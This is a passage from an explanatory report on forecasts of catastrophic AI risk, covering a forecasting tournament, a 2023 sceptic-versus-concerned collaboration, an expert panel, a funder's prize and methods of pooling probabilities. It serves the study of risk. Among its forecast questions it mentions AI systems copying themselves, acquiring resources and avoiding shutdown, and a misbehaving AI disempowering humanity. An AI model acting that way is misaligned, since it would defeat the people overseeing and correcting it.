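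The two groups also largely agreed about priorities. Before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a budget of $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that in the later survey superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but apparently saw AI as more neglected. Because participants had to divide a fixed budget, their answers show how they ranked the risks, but not whether they thought the total was worth spending.

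### Why so few people changed their minds

In the private first round, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38 and 3 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8, and the ratio matters more to someone who multiplies the probability by a loss. Both medians fell, so the superforecasters did not move toward the experts.

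Even the experts' shift is hard to interpret. Karger said it was statistically significant if one treats the forecasts as independent, but he put little weight on that, partly because other things were happening at the time, including news about AI safety. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters, and dropouts can change the median even if nobody changes their forecast. If five experts answer 1, 3, 6, 10 and 20 percent and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6 to 3 percent. Karger thinks the people who left would not have updated much anyway, and that those who stayed didn't either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

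Weak incentives are one possible reason. The prizes rewarded people for persuading others, but nothing rewarded them for changing their own minds about 2100. Even reciprocal scoring didn't, since someone can predict an opponent's answer perfectly and still think it's wrong. Participants also complained that the discussion was hard work. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for comments, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought that some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

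Lack of effort is unlikely to be the main reason the forecasters still disagreed, though better incentives and livelier discussion might have helped a little. The Institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and a smaller group that later spent much longer debating AI also reached little agreement.

Anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen, doesn't explain the gap well. All participants saw the same earlier estimates of AI risk, and a shared anchor should pull their estimates together unless one group resists it better. A person's own first answer is a more plausible anchor. Participants had to commit to a number before they heard opposing arguments, and may have spent the next months defending it.

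There is some evidence of distrust. Karger described a type of exchange in which an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Sceptics also argued in their written explanations that people had a poor record of forecasting advanced AI. One participant suggested that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

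But under the same rules, the same superforecasters and experts agreed closely about the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, which both groups put at about 0.004 percent by 2100. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids have hit the Earth, so both groups had a common record to work from. If they disagreed about AI simply because experts exaggerate all dangers, or because superforecasters ignore experts, they should have disagreed here too. This makes the lack of decisive evidence about AI a better explanation than general distrust, although distrust probably matters more when there is no record to settle an argument.

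Karger's team compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found that their short-term forecasts were much alike, so near-term events could do little to settle their disagreement about 2100. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two views after an event are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two views gave the event. If worried and unworried people both give a milestone a 30 percent chance, that ratio is 1, and reaching the milestone supports neither view.

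Karger, Rosenberg and their co-authors suspect a less flattering reason for the lack of movement. They argue that it would be puzzling if participants were careful Bayesians, but makes sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried others were about the long term. The overestimates do suggest that these people misjudged their opponents. The difference between their short-term and long-term forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who expects AI progress to accelerate could consistently expect little to happen in two years and a great deal in 80.

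People who gave higher probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological disasters. Karger sees no way to tell whether some people are just gloomier or have reasons to think the world copes badly with shocks in general. In either case, an argument about AI alone may not address the source of the forecasters' disagreement.

### Scoring the first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. These are the probabilities each group gave to the results AI systems achieved.

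| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

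By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result alone multiplies the odds in the experts' favour by 8.6 / 2.3, or nearly four. The four results together would multiply the odds by about 65 if they were independent, but the same rapid progress in language models lies behind all of them, so the real factor is probably much smaller. It still favours the experts as forecasters of AI progress.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They may have been closer on AI because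 they understood it better, or because experts tend to expect fast progress and AI happened to advance quickly.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual participants easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. The medians of everyone's forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, and there was weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule.

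The Institute had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long term, but the correlations between accuracy and worry were all close to zero. The accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions about energy and weapons, so it only roughly tests whether understanding AI makes people more worried. Still, the results don't support the claim that the best forecasters think AI is safe or the claim that they are alarmed.

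Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that doesn't mean their extinction estimates are wrong by a similar factor. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that AI systems able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. Among AI experts it rose from 2 to 6 percent. The question with this assumption didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction, so the increases may be slightly too large. Even with the assumption, the superforecasters' median was lower than the experts' median without it. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives, which none of the 38 questions tested.

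Reciprocal scores seem to favour the sceptics, since participants who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for AI experts, though only five experts were in that group. However, Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts with each other, so their high scores may reflect familiarity more than insight into AI. A person who assumed that most people shared their views would also score well if those views were common.

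Superforecasters' general reputation doesn't settle the matter either. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of earlier research, found surprisingly few studies comparing generalists with experts. In the best of these, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The review also calls it a common misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent.

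Waiting longer will help with some questions. The next answers are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. But waiting until 2100 would tell us very little about which group forecast extinction better. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity went extinct, and both groups thought survival was very likely. Experts gave it 97 percent and superforecasters 99.62 percent, so if humanity survives, someone who began by trusting the two groups equally should put the chance that the superforecasters were right at 50.7 percent.

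Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction. He advises people to repeat their calculations with each group's number and see whether the conclusion changes. A policy with a break-even probability of 0.5 percent for an AI catastrophe is worthwhile at both medians, 2.13 and 12 percent. If the 0.5 percent applies to extinction instead, the policy is worthwhile at the experts' 3 percent but not at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, and the scores give the minister very little help in deciding whom to trust.

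## Two later attempts to explain or narrow the gap

The tournament did not establish why well-informed people disagree so much about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since tried two other approaches. In 2023 it brought together 22 people with opposed views and paid them to work out what they were disagreeing about. Since 2025 it has run a large standing panel, which in 2026 forecast the chance of catastrophe if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid.

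### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, try to describe each other's views fairly, and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in full. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in December 2025.

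The organisers chose 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament. They also chose 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to answer above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested many of the concerned group. The organisers wanted a wide gap to study, so its size is not evidence of how common either view is among experts.

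The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. These are the answers in percent.

| | Sceptics at the start | Sceptics at the end | Concerned at the start | Concerned at the end |
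|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10 | 0.12 | 25 | 20 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.46 | 28.4 | 23.8 |
| Range | 0.0000001–3 | 0.0001–2 | 4–65 | 2.4–55 |

The result is reported with two sets of medians, and both are correct. The report's abstract gives the final medians, 0.12 and 20 percent. Lohn's figures in the first section, 0.1 and 25 percent, are the medians from before the discussions began. Both sets use the same definition.

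The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167, but the ratio between the means fell only from 53 to 52. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model that spring. One of the three went from 60 to 30 percent, partly for this reason. These three had become more hopeful that governments would act, but they had not adopted the sceptics' view of the technology.

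The strict definition accounts for some of the gap. It excludes a future in which AI takes control and many people survive. One participant's estimate fell because they had moved some probability to that outcome. The organisers therefore also asked about an event in which AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent. The difference was still large, but the ratio between them was much smaller than under the strict definition.

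As with the tournament's figures, whether the policy that breaks even at 0.5 percent is justified can depend on the definition of catastrophe. Only the concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe is above 0.5 percent, but both groups' medians for the deaths of 60 percent of humanity are. Several sceptics seem to have reasoned this way. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

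Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for worrying about AI. The new project gave them plenty of opportunity to do so, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Sceptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's position.

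By the end, both groups could list the other side's main arguments in roughly the other side's words, so the sceptics' low numbers are unlikely to come from ignorance of the arguments. This is weaker evidence about the concerned group, who spent less time and received no comparable course in sceptical thinking. People can also repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it compelling, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge.

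Opponents in other fields rarely convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent described some change of belief, 24 percent described none, and most of the rest said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had at least been able to run studies together and look at the results, which forecasters can't do for events in 2100.

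### Looking for questions that would change minds

The best available substitute was a crux, a question whose answer would change people's beliefs about the larger issue. The project looked mainly for cruxes that would be answered by 2030. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 short questions, on which each participant spent about ten minutes, and four longer ones that took about an hour.

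For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated what each person must believe if the event did not happen:

P(catastrophe if no event) = [P(catastrophe) − P(event) × P(catastrophe if event)] / [1 − P(event)]

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28 percent if they did. Then she must expect to lower it to about 15.7 percent if they don't, because (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 0.157.

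A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. An AI attack that killed millions would alarm nearly everyone, but a person who gives it one chance in a thousand doesn't expect to learn much from waiting to see whether it happens. The researchers therefore weighted each change of mind by its probability. One score measured how much a single person expected to change their estimate, and another measured how much closer two people would come to agreeing. Both used logarithms, so a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent could count for more than a change from 15 to 18 percent.

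The table shows some of the stronger candidates, with the concerned group's median first and the sceptics' second, in percent. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not fit the formula exactly.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25 / 1 | 25 / 1 | 22.8 / 0.10 |
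| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20 / 3 | 6 / 0.10 | 32.4 / 0.10 |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30 / 5 | 28 / 1 | 16.7 / 0.02 |
| War between major powers | 11.5 / 2 | 40 / 0.20 | 18.9 / 0.12 |
| AI causes two deadly incidents, the second worse | 5 / 0.25 | 17 / 1.3 | 23.4 / 0.10 |
| Economic growth above 15 percent in a year, by 2070 | 43 / 2 | 26 / 0.5 | 19.8 / 0.10 |

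Of the questions found in two months of searching, the first would do the most to bring the two sides together. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find this combination of abilities. Among all pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the median pair was 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer would narrow that gap to 21.48 points on average, a reduction of about 5 percent.

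This is less of a failure than it sounds, because the rules of probability limit what anyone could have found. A person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who says 0.1 percent can therefore see at most a 10 percent chance of moving to 1 percent, and at most a 1 in 200 chance of moving to 20 percent. A sceptic who expected to be persuaded would already be less sceptical. The same rule left the concerned group room to expect a large change. Someone at 20 percent could consistently see an 80 percent chance of ending up close to zero, provided that they would become almost certain of catastrophe otherwise. But the group didn't think anything they would learn by 2030 was likely to be so decisive.

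The 5 percent figure is for a single question, so several cruxes together might close much more of the gap by 2030. The researchers didn't ask what people would believe after several surprises at once. Many cruxes overlap, though, since alignment researchers are likely to be worried if AI evades shutdown.

The two groups were also waiting for different evidence. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes tended to involve alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Each group expected to learn a good deal from whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted people would signal surprising new information. That may be so, but it gives the minister little to look out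 for, because it doesn't specify that information.

Surprisingly, the median person in either group would have learned nothing about the risk from some familiar milestones, such as faster American economic growth by 2030 or apps and academic articles written entirely by AI. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the tournament and have kept doing so. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that they and the public underestimated it more than AI experts did over the previous 18 months. But most of the capability questions in the 2023 project would have moved the sceptics' median by a tenth of a percentage point or less, so many sceptics could be very surprised by AI's abilities and still see no reason to expect extinction.

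Such conditional forecasts can also be unstable. In a ten-minute version of the question about deadly incidents, the concerned group's median risk rose to 37 percent if the incidents happened. In the longer version, which the organisers had defined more carefully, it fell to 17 percent. A visible disaster could be evidence that AI is dangerous, or it could prompt governments to control AI, and people may reach a different answer when they have an hour to think.

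### Why they still disagreed

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would continue to require people.

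This difference in timing helps to explain why the groups nearly agreed about the risk over 1,000 years, which the sceptics put at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40. Those figures probably exaggerate how much the longer period narrowed the gap, because the question also covered milder outcomes, such as a halving of the population or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. Even so, many of the sceptics evidently think that advanced AI is dangerous but that the danger is distant. A government that takes this view has time to learn more before it acts.

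The groups also started from different assumptions about how the world changes. Sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly, which makes it hard to believe that a numerous and widely scattered species would go extinct within 80 years. Concerned participants started from what the arrival of humans did to other species, such as the large mammals on most continents. Both starting points are reasonable, and there is no agreed way to choose between them.

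They also disagreed about how much to trust a long theoretical argument. Sceptics stressed how many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. If catastrophe requires six steps, and each has a 40 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.4⁶, or 0.4 percent. At 80 percent per step, it is 26 percent. A twofold disagreement about each step becomes a 64-fold disagreement about the result, which may be one reason estimates of AI risk differ by orders of magnitude when opinions about its parts do not. Some concerned participants replied that survival requires many things to go right. If six safeguards must all work and each has an 80 percent chance, the probability of catastrophe is 74 percent.

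A person can accept every step of an argument and still reject its conclusion. Suppose an argument implies a 20 percent risk, but a sceptic believes that only one such argument in 100 is correct. The argument then adds only 0.2 percentage points to the sceptic's estimate. Explaining it more clearly won't help, because the sceptic distrusts the whole type of argument. Someone could study how often long theoretical arguments about new technologies have proved right. The Forecasting Research Institute lists a related question for future research: whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately. It also asks whether personality plays a part, since the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, but 22 people are far too few to establish that.

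A much larger study of public debate partly supports this account. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. The models divided each argument into premises, which could be facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about cause and effect, or value judgements. They then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the premises on which each pair fundamentally conflicted.

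Claims about cause and effect made up 40 percent of these basic conflicts but only 29 percent of the premises. Forecasts made up 26 percent of the conflicts and 11 percent of the premises. Claims about current facts made up 19 percent of the conflicts, about half of what their frequency would suggest, and values only 11 percent. The people compared included LeCun and Yampolskiy, who are near opposite ends of the table of individual estimates. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a failure could be corrected afterwards.

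These percentages count conflicts but don't measure how much each one contributes to anyone's probability, and podcast guests are an odd sample. But the adversarial collaboration used completely different methods and also found little sign of a moral dispute, so values are probably not the main cause of the gap. This is somewhat encouraging for the minister, because research may eventually settle a disagreement about causes.

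Koçak and colleagues are fairly hopeful that research and critical tests can narrow causal disagreements. The 2023 results give less reason for hope, at least before 2030. The podcast study may also miss part of the problem, because it looks for places where two people make incompatible claims about the same thing. Someone can distrust long arguments in general without ever stating that as a claim.

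### Forecasts that assume slow or rapid progress

The Institute's second project uses a large panel instead of intensive debate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer new questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too.

In its ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe, which would kill more than 10 percent of people. Respondents answered once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, which would leave AI as a capable assistant to human workers. They answered again assuming rapid progress, which would produce AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' medians for both cases. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk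 Forecasts* (2026) gives the medians without either assumption.

| Assumption about progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| None | 0.3 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| Rapid | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

Rapid progress multiplies the median risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than 12 for 2030. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

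To get from the conditional forecasts to the middle row, one needs the probability of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, reports that the average expert gave slow progress a 28 percent chance and rapid progress 23 percent, which leaves 49 percent for something in between. With these weights, an overall risk of 5 percent by 2100 implies a risk of about 4.4 percent in the middle scenario:

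0.28 × 2 + 0.49 × 4.4 + 0.23 × 10 ≈ 5

The calculation is rough because it mixes medians with averages and the weights are about a year older than the catastrophe forecasts. The Institute also corrected its description of the question behind the weights after a reader complained that the wording was confusing. That affects this calculation but not the forecasts of catastrophe within each scenario. The figures are at least consistent, in that the implied risk for the middle scenario lies between the other two.

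The 2% forecast is what the experts would believe if they learned that AI progress had been slow. Learning this might also persuade them that advanced AI is harder to build than they had thought, which would make the rest of the century look safer as well. A law that delayed the same technology for a few years wouldn't give them that evidence. It might help by giving people time to prepare, but the forecasts don't isolate that effect. The gap between the 10% and 2% forecasts therefore doesn't establish that slowing AI down would remove eight percentage points of risk, or that a policy that moved ten percentage points of probability from the rapid scenario to the slow one would reduce the risk by 0.8 points.

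Experts and superforecasters are closer together on smaller disasters. For an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the medians given earlier were 62 percent for experts and 70 percent for superforecasters, who are usually the less worried group. If such an event happens, both groups see an even chance that it will come by 2035. The forecasters most often expected it to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A government can act to protect power grids and hospitals from faulty AI before the argument about extinction is settled.

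The difficult step is from an event of this size to a global catastrophe, which the experts gave only a 2 percent chance of happening by 2050. Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The two groups in the 2023 project had also disagreed about how well society would respond.

### Whether assuming a scenario narrows the spread

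People can disagree about how likely a scenario is but agree about the risk within it, as the two hypothetical Harvard attendees do. Asking people to assume the scenario keeps disagreement about its likelihood out of their answers, but they may still disagree about the risk within it.

In a favourable case, this is enough to explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice puts the risk at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40. Both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent if it didn't. Almost all their disagreement is about the chance of such growth, which Alice puts at 1 percent and Bob at 44.

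The concerned group put the chance of explosive growth at 43 percent and the sceptics put it at 2 percent. But unlike Alice and Bob, they would still disagree if it happened, with median risks of 26 and 0.5 percent, a 52-fold difference. For each of the project's 37 questions, the concerned group's median risk was at least 13 times the sceptics', whichever answer was assumed. A smaller gap also persisted in the tournament's follow-up, where assuming cheap AI labour by 2070 only lowered the ratio of the experts' median extinction risk to the superforecasters' from about 9 to 6.

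It is not yet clear from the 2026 panel whether its scenarios work better. The Institute's summary gives only the experts' median catastrophe forecasts. It omits the superforecasters' answers and the quartiles, which would show how far experts disagreed within each scenario. The medians do allow a limited test. If everyone accepted the median forecasts of 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid progress, with moderate progress somewhere in between, their overall estimates would differ at most fivefold, even if some people were certain of slow progress and others of rapid progress. Disagreement about the speed of progress up to 2030 therefore could not by itself produce estimates of 0.1 and 50 percent.

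Disagreement about AI progress may explain even less of the difference between experts and superforecasters, who now expect similar progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If it arrives, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Any large disagreement they still have about catastrophe must come mostly from what they think such systems will do and how people will respond.

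Moving part of the disagreement into the probability of each scenario is still useful, because people will know roughly how fast AI has progressed by the end of 2030, while the argument about 2100 could go on for decades. The policy with a break-even probability of 0.5 percent is worth adopting now, since it passes the test at the experts' median for 2100 in either scenario. A stricter policy that breaks even at 6 percent would fail at today's overall median of 5 percent but pass at the median of 10 percent for rapid progress. The minister could draft it now and bring it into force only if progress proves rapid, though that is also when there would be the least time to do so.

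## How two philanthropic funders used the estimates

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried to decide in advance what would change its grants. It published its probabilities for AI, named the values that would change its thinking, and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone whose arguments moved its probabilities to those values.

### The Future Fund's prize

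Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, gave three estimates. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transforms the world to a similar degree.

| Question | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15 percent | 7 or 35 percent | below 3 or above 75 percent |
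| AGI by 2043 | 20 percent | 10 or 45 percent | below 3 or above 75 percent |
| AGI by 2100 | 60 percent | 30 percent | no prize |

The 15 percent is a conditional forecast. If it applied whenever AGI arrived, the unconditional risk would be 3 percent (0.15 × 0.20) from AGI developed by 2043 and 9 percent (0.15 × 0.60) from AGI developed by 2100.

Beckstead said the numbers were his own and might not match his colleagues' views. He described them as "fair betting odds" rather than statistical results, which makes them subjective probabilities in de Finetti's sense. Unusually for such probabilities, a funder promised to act on them.

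Beckstead wrote that the fund's AI work might be "a misguided sideshow", that the fund might need to focus on AI even more, or that it might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. Learning that any of these was true, he wrote, would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. He did not say which grants it would cancel at 7 percent or add at 35 percent, only that large changes in probability would have clearer consequences and be easier to recognise.

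These "large" changes are small compared with the disagreements in the previous sections, since 7 and 35 percent are each only a little more than a factor of two from 15 percent. In the 2022 tournament's follow-up question about cheap AI labour, the AI experts' median of 6 percent was below the fund's 7 percent threshold and the superforecasters' 1 percent was below 3 percent, although extinction by 2100 is a narrower event than the one the fund was estimating. Plenty of thoughtful people already held views that would have changed the fund's plans, but the fund lacked a reason to adopt them.

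A funder that judges challenges to its own beliefs has a conflict of interest. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. The fund therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought an entrant deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the entrant could still receive at least $200,000.

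Nobody found out how well this would work because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, while the competition was still open, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note, in a personal capacity, that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

### How one survey produced both 1.6 and 17 percent

Alex Bates's *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, an essay written for the competition, reached an estimate of about 1.6 percent, low enough for the $1.5 million prize. It later won $25,000 in a contest run by Open Philanthropy (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The essay illustrates how much an estimate can depend on pooling, the step that combines several people's probabilities into one.

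Bates surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk. They gave a probability for each of six steps to catastrophe, including developers finding it hard to build AI with the right goals and a misbehaving AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity. Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiply the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the results were below 3 percent and about one in 20 were 50 percent or higher.

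Bates summarised these results with the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), so 20 percent becomes 0.25. It then multiplies all n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no role in judging the prize objected that the arithmetic mean was the right summary. That mean was 9.65 percent, which was above the 7 percent line and so would not have earned a prize for changing the fund's mind.

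Two groups of four imaginary advisers show when the choice matters.

| Estimates, in percent | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 12, 16 | 10.3 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 0.01, 0.1, 1, 40 | 10.3 percent | 0.5 percent |

The arithmetic and geometric means nearly agree for the first group, whose estimates are within a factor of about three. They differ twentyfold for the second group, whose estimates span more than three orders of magnitude. The 40 percent estimate in that group accounts for 97 percent of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean gives low estimates much more influence, as the earlier example with a zero showed.

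One person who says 90 percent for effect can therefore dominate an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean depends on whether people answer one in ten thousand or one in a million, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with odds showed that people judge that difference badly.

The best argument for the arithmetic mean comes from betting. The commenter imagined two coins, one fair and the other equally likely to have a 2 or a 98 percent chance of landing heads. A player wins $80 if both land heads and otherwise loses $20. The chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent. Over many such games, the player would win 25 percent of the time, which is the arithmetic mean, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 9 percent, and a player who relied on it would turn down the bet.

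The geometric mean has a different advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose all four advisers see evidence that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should double their odds, which also doubles the geometric mean of their odds. The result is the same whether the minister pools the advisers' views before or after they see the evidence, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds was also more accurate than the arithmetic mean and the median in two large comparisons of forecasts with outcomes. Such comparisons can only use questions that have been answered, so they provide little evidence about how to pool estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe.

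Some defenders of the geometric mean recommend the arithmetic mean for combining rival models when only one can be right. Bates's simulated results fit that case, since Bates described them as worlds we might be living in, and we live in only one. The fund had also defined its probabilities as fair betting odds. The commenter's 9.65 percent was therefore the better summary for this prize, and Bates's argument did not justify moving the fund below 3 percent. Bates did not insist on the 1.6 percent, and thought the distribution of possible risks mattered more than any average.

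Randomly mixing the answers also lowered the result, whichever mean is used. In the previous section's six-step example, chances of 40 and 80 percent per step gave overall estimates of 0.4 and 26 percent, with an arithmetic mean of 13 percent. If a computer picks 40 or 80 percent at random for each step, the average result is only 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent. Mixing assumes that someone who is too pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be too pessimistic about the next. That is doubtful, because a person's general view of technology or human institutions can affect all six answers.

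Bates reported what happens when each respondent's answers stay together.

| Treatment of the 42 people's answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's six answers multiplied together | 17.3 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Answers mixed at random between people | 9.65 percent | 1.6 percent |

The same survey could therefore have supported an estimate slightly above the fund's own 15 percent or one low enough to win $1.5 million. A funder that promises to act when a probability crosses a threshold also needs to choose how to pool the answers before it sees them. Otherwise an analyst can choose the method that gives the preferred result.

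Bates advised funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and that advice doesn't depend on either mean. Suppose a precaution costs 6 units and is worth 1 unit for each percentage point of risk, and the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 19 percent. A funder that knows only the average of 10 percent should buy the precaution, and expects to gain 4 units. A funder that could learn the true figure first would buy it only if the risk was 19 percent, and would expect to gain half of 13, or 6.5 units, so the information is worth up to 2.5 units. If the two possibilities were 9 and 11 percent, the information would be worth nothing, because the funder would buy the precaution in both cases.

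### Open Philanthropy's contest and later grants

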